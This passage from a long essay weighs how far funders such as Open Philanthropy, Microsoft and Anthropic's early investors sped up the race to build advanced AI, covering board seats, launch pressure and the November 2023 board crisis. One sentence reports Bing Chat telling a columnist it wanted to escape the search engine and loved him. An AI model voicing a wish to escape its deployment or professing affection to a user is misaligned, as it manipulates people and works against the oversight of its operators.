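If the three rows have probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, the grant sped up OpenAI by an expected six weeks or so. The effect on the race was presumably smaller, since other labs would have made some of the same discoveries. If each month that OpenAI gained sped up the whole field by a week, the expected effect on the race was about ten days.

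That last ratio is the weakest part of the estimate. It may be too low, because rivals later hurried to answer OpenAI's products, or too high, because a lab that received billions from 2019 onwards could have made up a small early delay. Still, the grant was too large a part of OpenAI's budget for anyone to assume it had no effect, though investors later paid so much more that it could not have caused the race.

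### Hoffman's objection

The fullest criticism came almost immediately, in Ben Hoffman's 2017 blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Hoffman argued that the lab did harm whether or not its research was heading towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If it was, a second strong lab would make DeepMind hurry, and OpenAI's habit of publishing would help others join the race. Even if it wasn't, OpenAI would take money, attention and recruits that might have gone to research on controlling such systems.

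Hoffman thought the research would probably not come close to superintelligence. That now looks wrong, given what OpenAI's models can do, so his warning about an arms race matters more than he expected. The worry about diverted resources also had some basis. The grant was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four organisations working on the long-term problem combined, and the board seat would take up much of Karnofsky's time for AI safety.

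Hoffman's readers made some good replies. One pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had research groups before OpenAI existed, so it was wrong to describe a contest between two labs. Another thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to start a race, because it had shocked governments in East Asia. Hoffman conceded that he might have overrated DeepMind. By these accounts, OpenAI did less to cause the race, but the field was already competitive, which is a reason for a worried donor to be more careful about adding to the competition.

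Another reply was that researchers who had often ignored safety warnings from outsiders would listen to a lab with impressive results. This is probably the strongest argument for doing safety work and building advanced AI in the same lab. But the lab would have to keep producing impressive results, so its safety staff's influence would depend on the progress that worries them.

Shortly afterwards, Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, asked what OpenAI was getting from the deal. The $30 million was only 3 percent of OpenAI's supposed $1 billion in funding, so he reasoned that the lab must have wanted something other than cash, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. He expected that a year later, someone deciding how to help with AI safety would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of safety grants and assume that the experts approved.

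One reader replied that the billion dollars had been pledged but OpenAI did not yet have it. Tax filings have since proved this reader right, so Hoffman's inference from the low price fails. But his objection still stands, because he had already argued that if the money was a large sum to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was substantially enlarging a lab he considered dangerous.

The endorsement may also have mattered. Critics who returned to the subject after 2023 said the connection had encouraged people worried about AI to take jobs at OpenAI, where many worked on making models more capable. One defender of the grant guesses that such people brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. If the grant accounts for 5 percent of that, it sped up advanced AI by between nine days and eight weeks through recruitment, which could easily exceed the effect of the money.

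The 5 percent is also a guess, and the defender thinks most of these people would have worked at OpenAI anyway. Amodei and Christiano were there before the grant. Some of the recruits also did useful safety research, which counts in the grant's favor. Even so, a funder with a reputation for caution should count the use of its name as a downside of the grant. Tallinn's name, similarly, was worth more to DeepMind than his 1 percent stake.

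### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky answered the critics in a January 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He accepted that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also done good and set some important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the dangers than whatever company would have existed in its place. He wanted people to judge the grant separately from the lab, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

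His point about the company in OpenAI's place is plausible, but it is a better defense of the lab than of the grant. OpenAI would have existed either way, so Open Philanthropy can take credit only for what its money and its director changed, not for keeping a worse company out. Judging the grant separately is fair, as long as the judgment covers the $30 million of general support as well as the board seat.

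He also said that funders must not act on a theory that a little more research would have shown to be badly wrong, though they can't avoid every unintended harm and shouldn't try to avoid harm at all costs. This seems a reasonable test of blame, because it depends on what a funder could have found out at the time.

The grant has a mixed record on that test. Open Philanthropy published its reasons and its conflicts of interest, which is more than most investors do. Yet the Good Ventures notice does not mention that the money might speed up AI, although Scott Alexander had described the danger of a shrinking lead fifteen months earlier. The notice was short, but acceleration was the plan's main downside, and later critics complained that the fuller published case neglected it too.

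The defender who worried about recruitment roughly estimated that making the race 0.001 percent faster would be well worth it if it made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. A critic replied, with great uncertainty, that a speed-up of 0.1 percent might do more harm than the extra focus did good. If advanced AI was twenty years away in 2017, 0.001 percent is less than two hours and 0.1 percent is about a week. The ten days estimated above are more than the critic's figure. The defender agreed that the true figure was probably far above 0.001 percent, so the board seat needs to have a fairly large benefit to justify the grant.

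### What the board seat bought

Filings on ProPublica list Karnofsky as a director of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He was one of five directors in 2017 and one of seven in 2020, so the others could outvote him. People close to the grant say that he pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and that this led to improvements they can't describe because of confidentiality agreements. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it, just as they couldn't check what Google's ethics board did for DeepMind.

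The public achievements are hard to credit to the board seat. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and, as the OpenAI Foundation notes, contributed to the basic work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. But he was there before Karnofsky joined the board, so the seat could at most have protected his team or helped it grow. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. This makes models easier to direct, which is a gain for safety, but it also helped turn them into products that people would pay for.

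Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first investment. He had a specific duty to oversee governance, so he shares responsibility for those decisions unless he opposed them. He could defend them as necessary because OpenAI was raising so little from donations. But a plan to make OpenAI more careful should have included some protection against the pressure to earn money, and Open Philanthropy has not shown that it secured any.

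The new investors also ended Open Philanthropy's financial influence. Donations to the non-profit fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020 and $3,066 in 2021. A donor could no longer affect the lab by threatening to withhold the next payment, so safety-minded directors had only their votes and their ability to persuade.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Some observers guess that Karnofsky recommended her, but it is unclear whether Open Philanthropy had any say in the choice.

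Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in November 2018. In a deposition played at the Musk trial, she said she had joined believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors. The structure worked only if executives kept the board informed, and the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and McCauley and Helen Toner lost their seats.

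Little of that influence remained after they left. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the same jury that she had worried because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of very capable AI.

Defenders of the grant reply that this criticism judges the board seat by one bad week. When the board dismissed Altman, forecasters betting on the outcome thought he might well not return. If he hadn't, they argue, critics would not now call the board's influence weak. Some who still think the grant was reasonable say the mistake came later, when the safety community failed to protect the valuable influence it had paid for. At the start of 2023, roughly half the board seemed to care about catastrophic risk, and a year later none of those directors remained.

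Open Philanthropy may have been able to gain a say in OpenAI's decisions for less money. One of Hoffman's readers suggested in 2017 that OpenAI might have given Karnofsky a board seat for free because it valued his advice. OpenAI has since appointed Christiano to the board of the foundation that controls the company, with a place on its safety committee. The foundation says his appointment builds on governance arrangements that include commitments made during reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those officials influenced OpenAI without funding it, though they had legal powers that no donor has.

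### Answering for oversight

Holding Open Philanthropy responsible for everything the board did or failed to do would be too harsh. A charity's directors owe loyalty to the charity and its mission, so a donor may not tell them how to vote. Toner no longer worked for Open Philanthropy when she joined the board, and there is no sign that it directed McCauley.

Open Philanthropy remained responsible after the money was spent, because it had used the promise of oversight to justify paying for risky research. Similarly, someone might fund a chemical plant near a town and defend this by saying that he will appoint the safety inspector. He would be to blame if he appointed someone with no access to the control room or made no plan for what happens when the inspector leaves, though he wouldn't be to blame for every leak.

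Open Philanthropy could have asked for equivalent terms in 2017 without foreseeing ChatGPT. It might have sought a right to name Karnofsky's successor, a way for staff to reach the directors without going through the chief executive, and limits on how far investors could change the lab's purpose. OpenAI could have refused, which would have been useful evidence of how much influence the grant could buy. If Open Philanthropy obtained such terms, it hasn't said so publicly.

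Open Philanthropy could also have spoken more openly once its board seat was no longer effective. Directors must keep many things confidential, which makes public criticism difficult, and Hoffman had feared that the partnership would discourage such criticism. In 2022, when somebody asked Karnofsky whether OpenAI made departing staff promise not to criticise it, he said that he didn't know and hadn't signed such an agreement himself. He had left the board by then, so he no longer had a director's right to find out. But if the grant had made people trust OpenAI more, he and Open Philanthropy had some duty to tell them when that trust was no longer justified.

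The board seat also affects how much blame Open Philanthropy could bear. Lepora and Goodin list helping to make the plan as a factor that increases complicity, and a director does that in a way that an ordinary donor doesn't. The seat is the best justification for the grant if Karnofsky made OpenAI more careful, but if he went along with the decision to compete, Open Philanthropy bears more of the blame than a donor who gave the same $30 million without taking a board seat.

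## Microsoft, OpenAI and the pressure to launch

Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million and got a seat on its board. Microsoft committed $13 billion without getting a seat, but ended up with far more influence. As OpenAI's strategic partner, Microsoft could push the lab to move faster without ordering it to launch anything.

### How a partner can hurry a lab

The most detailed study of such deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator. FTC staff read internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They removed names from many findings to protect trade secrets, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding describes.

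The deals required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investors' cloud services, so the labs received much of the money as computing power. They could use this to train and run models, but not to pay their staff while they waited to launch. The investors got some of their money back as revenue, and earned more whenever the labs' products attracted more users. They also risked less than ordinary shareholders. One cloud company reckoned that it could rent the servers to someone else or use them itself if the lab ran out of money.

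Sales rights can affect launch dates. At least one lab could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. Such a rule can delay a lab when its partner isn't ready, but it also gives the partner's managers influence over when the lab releases its models. If the partner also has direct access to the models, it can launch its own product with them.

The main pressure on a lab probably comes from its need for the next payment. A lab that will need several billion dollars next year has to produce whatever its main investor wants to see by then, and the investor only has to mention what that is.

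OpenAI knew about this danger when it took Microsoft's money. OpenAI (2019) explained in its announcement of the deal that the most obvious way to pay for computing power was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license some of its technology through Microsoft instead, but three and a half years later it was selling subscriptions to ChatGPT.

### Three investments and a fear of Google

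Microsoft began supplying OpenAI with cheap computing power in 2016. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in Musk's lawsuit that this was a loss leader, a discount offered in the hope of good publicity, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft refused because of the cost. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (AI chips), according to court exhibits reported by GeekWire.

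In June 2019 Scott sent an email to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates explaining why he had changed his mind. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Scott had been "highly dismissive" of the leading labs while they competed at games. Then they used the same infrastructure to build language models, which Microsoft struggled to copy. Google's model BERT had only 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), yet Microsoft took about six months to train its own version, even though it had Google's design. Google had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning, and this made him "very, very worried".

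Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own AI.

| Date | Sum | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for another billion | Microsoft becomes the only cloud supplier, gets a licence to sell OpenAI's technology and can veto major decisions |
| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion | Microsoft does not disclose the investment until January 2023 |
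| January 2023 | $10 billion | Microsoft remains the only cloud supplier and has a target return of $92 billion on all its investments |

The target return was about seven times Microsoft's investment and would grow by 20 percent a year from 2025, doubling in four years. Nadella answered in court that the return could just as easily have been zero. OpenAI had presented its cap on investors' profits as protection for its mission, but Hood noted in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies. She expected Microsoft to make far more from selling computing power anyway. That gave Microsoft an interest in how much people used OpenAI's models as well as in OpenAI's value.

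Microsoft had a veto because investors who had supplied most of the money had to approve major decisions, including mergers, and Microsoft had supplied 85 percent. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as human experts in most fields), OpenAI would stop competing and help. Dario Amodei, then still at OpenAI, had put this promise at the top of his list of safety demands. When he found the merger clause, he felt that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", according to a 2026 New Yorker investigation that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. His figure seems too high, because OpenAI could have helped a rival without merging with it, but a commercial investor could now block one of the ways for OpenAI to leave the race.

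The same investigation reports that Karnofsky, then a director, objected to the for-profit arm because he thought it undervalued the non-profit. According to notes from the time, he voted against it, but the official minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees also remember him abstaining. If he did vote no, he bears less responsibility for the structure that allowed Microsoft to invest, though his reported objection was to the non-profit's valuation, not to the race to build advanced AI.

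Microsoft can't easily argue that someone else would have funded OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported that Nadella told the court he was proud Microsoft had backed the lab when other potential investors had passed. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the total, everyone else had supplied only about $175 million. Amazon was a possible substitute, since OpenAI had used its servers until moving to Microsoft's in late 2016, and Scott had worried in 2018 that the lab would go back. But nobody has produced evidence that Amazon would have offered a billion dollars in 2019. If Microsoft had refused and followed Gates's advice, it would still have joined the race, but several years behind Google.

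Microsoft also understood how commercial money would change the lab. When Scott heard in March 2018 that OpenAI was planning a commercial arm, he wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to bring researchers together so that OpenAI could build a closed, for-profit one on top of it.

### From ChatGPT to Bing Chat

By 2022 the next investment seemed to depend on sales. Mira Murati, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott said OpenAI had to reach it to justify another investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI expanded its sales team and its business with corporate customers. The evidence that Microsoft demanded this is second-hand, and a chief executive who wants his staff to sell more has a reason to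 say that the investor insists on it. Altman was also eager to move fast himself, and had told Microsoft during the 2021 negotiations that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, apparently on its own initiative. Altman called it a "research preview" of existing technology, and no public message shows Microsoft asking for it. OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley found out about the launch from screenshots on Twitter. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

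In December the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had reassigned teams to respond. In January the newspaper described a Google presentation that included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept when it released AI. This is unusually direct evidence that one lab's launch made another less cautious. Google's response came before Microsoft had released anything of its own in response to ChatGPT.

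Microsoft then added to the pressure. In mid-January Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but offered to be flexible, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". OpenAI also had its own reason to charge, since it had run out of computing capacity and turned away 50 million people. Microsoft announced the $10 billion investment later that month, and OpenAI began selling subscriptions on 1 February.

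Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. The next day, Microsoft presented Bing Chat, which added OpenAI's technology to its search engine. In an interview with The Verge, Nadella said he hoped Google would respond and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Because he openly hoped for a response, Microsoft can't call Google's haste an unforeseen side effect, even though executives often taunt their competitors.

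Bing Chat soon told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft quickly limited the number of replies in a conversation, as Roach reported at Digital Trends. The episode was more embarrassing than harmful, but Microsoft had received warnings. Fortune (2023) found that users in India had complained about Sydney months earlier. OpenAI had also advised Microsoft to go slowly because the inaccurate and strange answers might take time to fix, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

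The Indian tests raise a more serious problem. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review any sufficiently capable model before its first release. Microsoft has cited the board's review of GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, as an example of its care. But according to the New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied this and later admitted it. McCauley heard about "the breach" from an employee as she left an OpenAI board meeting, although Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors.

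That test was open to criticism even at the time, because Microsoft had agreed to a rule meant to keep commercial pressure out of decisions about when a model was ready, and it broke the rule before the first important release. OpenAI's management wasn't reliable about safety reviews either. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman once wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board.

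### Enabling, encouraging and demanding a launch

OpenAI did resist the pressure in one important case. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't release it under its own name until March 2023, a long wait for a company negotiating for $10 billion. In the meantime, it gave early versions to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks and asked them to look for dangerous uses, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) describes. However, Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing five weeks before OpenAI's release, so the delay applied only to OpenAI's own products.

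A funder can enable, encourage or demand a launch, and these actions don't deserve equal blame. It enables a launch by supplying something the lab needs, such as chips. It encourages one by asking for the product or making an early date more attractive. It demands one if the lab will lose something by waiting, such as the next investment.

Microsoft certainly enabled ChatGPT. In 2020 it built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, then one of the five largest publicly disclosed, and it supplied most of the investment. Nadella's texts show that Microsoft also encouraged the paid version, though OpenAI was already preparing one.

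There is no public evidence that Microsoft demanded the launch of any particular model. The closest thing to such a demand is the revenue target. A lab can't earn $100 million without selling something, so if Altman reported the condition accurately, Microsoft demanded that OpenAI become a product company but let it choose the products and launch dates. Microsoft is therefore partly responsible for OpenAI's general haste, but OpenAI's managers are mainly responsible for when and how they launched ChatGPT.

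Bing Chat and the Indian test are different because Microsoft released those products itself. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, Microsoft was a principal and OpenAI was the contributor. OpenAI had supplied the model under a contract that let Microsoft ignore its advice, and it kept supplying models afterwards. A lab that takes money on such terms gives up some control over how carefully its models are released.

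Microsoft can reasonably defend early release in general, because companies find many faults only when ordinary people use a product, and it is better to find them while the models are too weak to do much damage. The public learned a good deal about these systems from Bing Chat's oddities, with little harm done. Microsoft also had a better record than most on AI ethics, as Semafor pointed out when it covered the Indian tests. But people learn from an early release only if the company tells them about it, and Microsoft did not at first disclose its tests of the chatbot in India or what it had learned from them. The defence also does little to address the effect on Google, which had to decide how careful to be while a competitor was trying to embarrass it.

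### The five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, told Nadella and Scott about the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ him. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, and Microsoft soon extended the offer to all of OpenAI's staff. Nadella later confirmed an estimate that hiring them, matching their pay and replacing their OpenAI shares would have cost about $25 billion.

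The offer made it much easier for employees to rebel. Fortune (2023) reported that most of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Other investors also pressed the board. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and many employees would lose a lot of money if the sale collapsed. Reuters reported that some investors were considering legal action against the board.

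On Tuesday Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about who should sit on the new board. Nadella opposed Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and the venture capitalist Bing Gordon. He later testified that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. Scott also opposed Greene, with a "strong strong no". That night OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) judged that the company had done very well out of it. Microsoft also got a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were examining the partnership.

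Microsoft's defenders say that it did what any large investor would do. It had billions of dollars at stake, products that relied on OpenAI's models, and almost no notice of Altman's dismissal. Nadella told the court that he never got a clear reason for the dismissal, and he described the board's handling of it as "amateur city" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). He feared that the staff would leave for competitors, which would not have improved safety. He also said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion of the board candidates and that the board could have ignored it. Bret Taylor, who became chairman, testified that the outgoing directors technically appointed the new ones, according to California Insider.

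They can also deny that Microsoft overrode a safety decision. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive who replaced Murati, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Nadella testified that he didn't think the problem was safety.

I find that last argument too narrow. The directors' complaint was that they couldn't trust what Altman told them, and directors who lack honest information can't judge whether a launch is safe. They had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, and Altman hadn't told them about the Indian test. Some of them had concluded that his job "entrusted him with the future of humanity" and that he was unfit for it, according to the New Yorker article quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*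 (2026). The power to dismiss him was the main protection OpenAI's structure offered against the pressures investors create.

Microsoft's offer made that power nearly useless. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they could continue the same work, because Microsoft already owned the computers and had a licence to the technology. Nadella had said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". No other employer could have made such an offer, so the argument from replaceability is weak here.

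So Microsoft protected its investment in an ordinary way, and in doing so overrode a safety check. I blame it only moderately for the job offer, because Nadella had two days to act and the board had given him no safety reason that he could have respected. Microsoft's part in choosing the directors is harder to excuse. Nadella's stated objections to Greene and Gordon were about competition, although the directors of a charity are supposed to serve its mission. He did suggest Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board. But nothing in the published messages suggests that Microsoft asked for directors who understood dangerous AI or for a full inquiry into the board's complaint, though it had enough influence that week to get both.

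Musk's lawsuit accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. The jury found that he had sued too late, so the court never settled whether Microsoft had done so.

### Microsoft's stake and rights since October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional company, with its non-profit as a minority shareholder. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but under the 2019 agreement the change needed its approval. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of the year, so Microsoft was in an unusually strong position and could have made almost any reasonable request.

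The two companies closed the deal on 28 October 2025. Microsoft got 27 percent of the new company, worth about $135 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion, and the deal removed the cap on Microsoft's returns. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts. Six days later OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

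The deal also changed what would happen if OpenAI built AGI. Previously, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built it, and Microsoft would lose access to later models. Now an independent panel must make the declaration, and Microsoft's rights to the technology last until 2032 either way. The old clause let the non-profit keep the most powerful models out of a commercial partner's products. It also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare success early, so an independent panel is better in that respect. The other published terms concern money and access to technology, and there is no sign that Microsoft used its veto to ask for slower or more careful launches.

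The companies have since loosened the partnership. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported the change in July, though GeekWire had described much the same terms in May. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are now reportedly capped at a total of $38 billion.

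OpenAI therefore depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2022, and Microsoft would find it harder to hurry the lab or slow it down. Microsoft still profits from OpenAI's growth. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Microsoft is also free to compete with OpenAI, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that the company is building its own frontier models. Microsoft now earns more when OpenAI speeds up, and has to speed up its own research to keep pace.

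## Anthropic's first investors

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI helped create a competitor. Dario Amodei, who had objected to the deal's terms, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former colleagues. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the group thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mention personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman.

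Anthropic's founders raised their first money largely from people who shared their fears about AI. Two of these investors had already backed labs that professed caution. Tallinn had invested in DeepMind to gain influence there, and Moskovitz's fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board. Neither lab had slowed down as a result, so both men had some reason to doubt that Anthropic would be different.

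### The early funding rounds

| Round | Sum | Leader | Other investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, Tallinn, McClave, the Center for Emerging Risk Research |
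| Series C, May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | Google, Salesforce Ventures and others |

Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and was the best-known donor in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Ellison and Nishad Singh worked for his companies. Bankman-Fried invested about $500 million in Anthropic through his trading firm, Alameda Research, in October 2021, months before Anthropic announced the round. According to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), this bought about 13.56 percent of the company. The shares carried no votes. Anthropic then had around 40 employees and no product.

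FTX supplied 71 percent of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. That was more than Epoch AI's estimate of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in 2023. If early money sped Anthropic up, most of the effect probably came from FTX, but debate about the early investors is mostly about Tallinn and Moskovitz.

### What the founders said about the frontier

Investors could see from the public record that Anthropic would build stronger AI. When Anthropic (2021) announced the first round, Amodei said the company's goal was research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, though it would focus on research at first. Anthropic said the money from the second round would pay for large-scale experiments on the safety of big models. It did not promise in either announcement to stay behind other labs.

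Some people came away from private conversations believing that Anthropic had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. Moskovitz wrote online that it did, but his post is no longer available and is known only through people who read it. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, recalled discussing the subject with Amodei in October 2022 and coming away with much the same understanding, that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for another lab to move first. A critic of the company reports that Nishad Singh also had this impression, but has published no document to support it.

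Anthropic employees have since said the idea was a priority at the time but never a commitment, and one says that before joining they never got the impression it was a commitment. Branwen's conversation also took place after both funding rounds, so it is better evidence of Amodei's thinking in 2022 than of what he told investors before they invested. Most likely, Amodei described an intention that some listeners took as a promise. He benefited from the misunderstanding whether or not he knew about it, and if he did know, he should have corrected it.

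The founders acted on the intention at first. Singh (2026) recounts in *Anthropic* that they finished training the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research because they feared that releasing it would start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By April 2023, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, according to a pitch document obtained by TechCrunch. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' best models.

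According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic promised in September 2023 to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe, then removed that promise in February 2026. This was its clearest written promise, but it came too late for the first investors to have relied on it.

An investor who was told that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier has a better excuse than one who only hoped it would. But such an important condition should have been in the contract, and nobody has produced a contract that contains it. Musk had the excuse in 2015 that he would have some direct control over OpenAI as co-chair. By 2021 Moskovitz had seen OpenAI turn commercial even though his foundation's director had a seat on its board, so he had less excuse for relying on a conversation.

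### An investor who refused

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for an early design for digital money, was also invited to join the first round. He declined, mentioned this publicly in 2023 and explained it more fully in 2025. The first round had valued Anthropic at $1 billion, and by the time he gave that fuller explanation, the company was planning a round at $170 billion.

Dai thought that investing would add to the risk of catastrophe. He also didn't want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. The company had invited several people known for worrying about AI to invest, and he suspected that it wanted their implied approval. He had considered that it might want their oversight instead, but the offer was for a share in a vehicle that pooled small investors' money, and the vehicle's manager, who wasn't known for concern about AI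 risk, would hold the votes. He also feared that owning a stake would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

Another participant in the discussion told Dai that he could have invested and criticised the company anyway, since his money was too small to matter. A third replied that this is harder than it sounds, because a company can shut a critical investor out of later funding rounds, and an investor who lobbies for strict regulation may lose money if he succeeds.

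The one weakness of Dai's refusal was that hardly anyone knew about it. He had formed his view of Amodei partly from a private document about scaling up AI, and thought it would be bad manners to discuss it publicly. By refusing, he avoided endorsing Anthropic and kept his judgement independent, but he didn't warn the engineers who were deciding whether to work there.

### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn answered the criticism in 2025, referring to Dai's decision. He said critics wrongly imply that, without his investment, AI would not have happened or would have developed much more slowly. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that venture firms would have funded Anthropic from the start in most alternative histories. He added that he gives away more when he is richer, and that he thinks his giving matters most in a world where AI moves fast. His policy was roughly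 to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe.

The argument about giving depends heavily on the one about venture firms. If Anthropic would have grown just as quickly without Tallinn's investment, even a small increase in his donations would make it worthwhile. If his money sped up the company's growth, the donations would have to do more good than the faster growth did harm, and some philosophers doubt that good deeds can make up for imposing a risk on other people.

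Tallinn was right that the investment would make him richer. Anthropic has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). But shares in a private company are hard to sell, so he may not be able to spend the money soon enough. He conceded that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon, which is when he says his donations are most needed. The fund that handles about half his giving listed $16 million in grants in 2022 and $41 million in 2024, but cryptocurrency prices also affected how much he could give.

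### Would venture firms have paid in 2021?

Tallinn compared Anthropic with other labs founded by former OpenAI staff, and the recent ones support him. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after it began, and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025, both before releasing a product. But by then investors had seen from ChatGPT what language models could earn, and from Anthropic that people who left OpenAI could build a serious rival.

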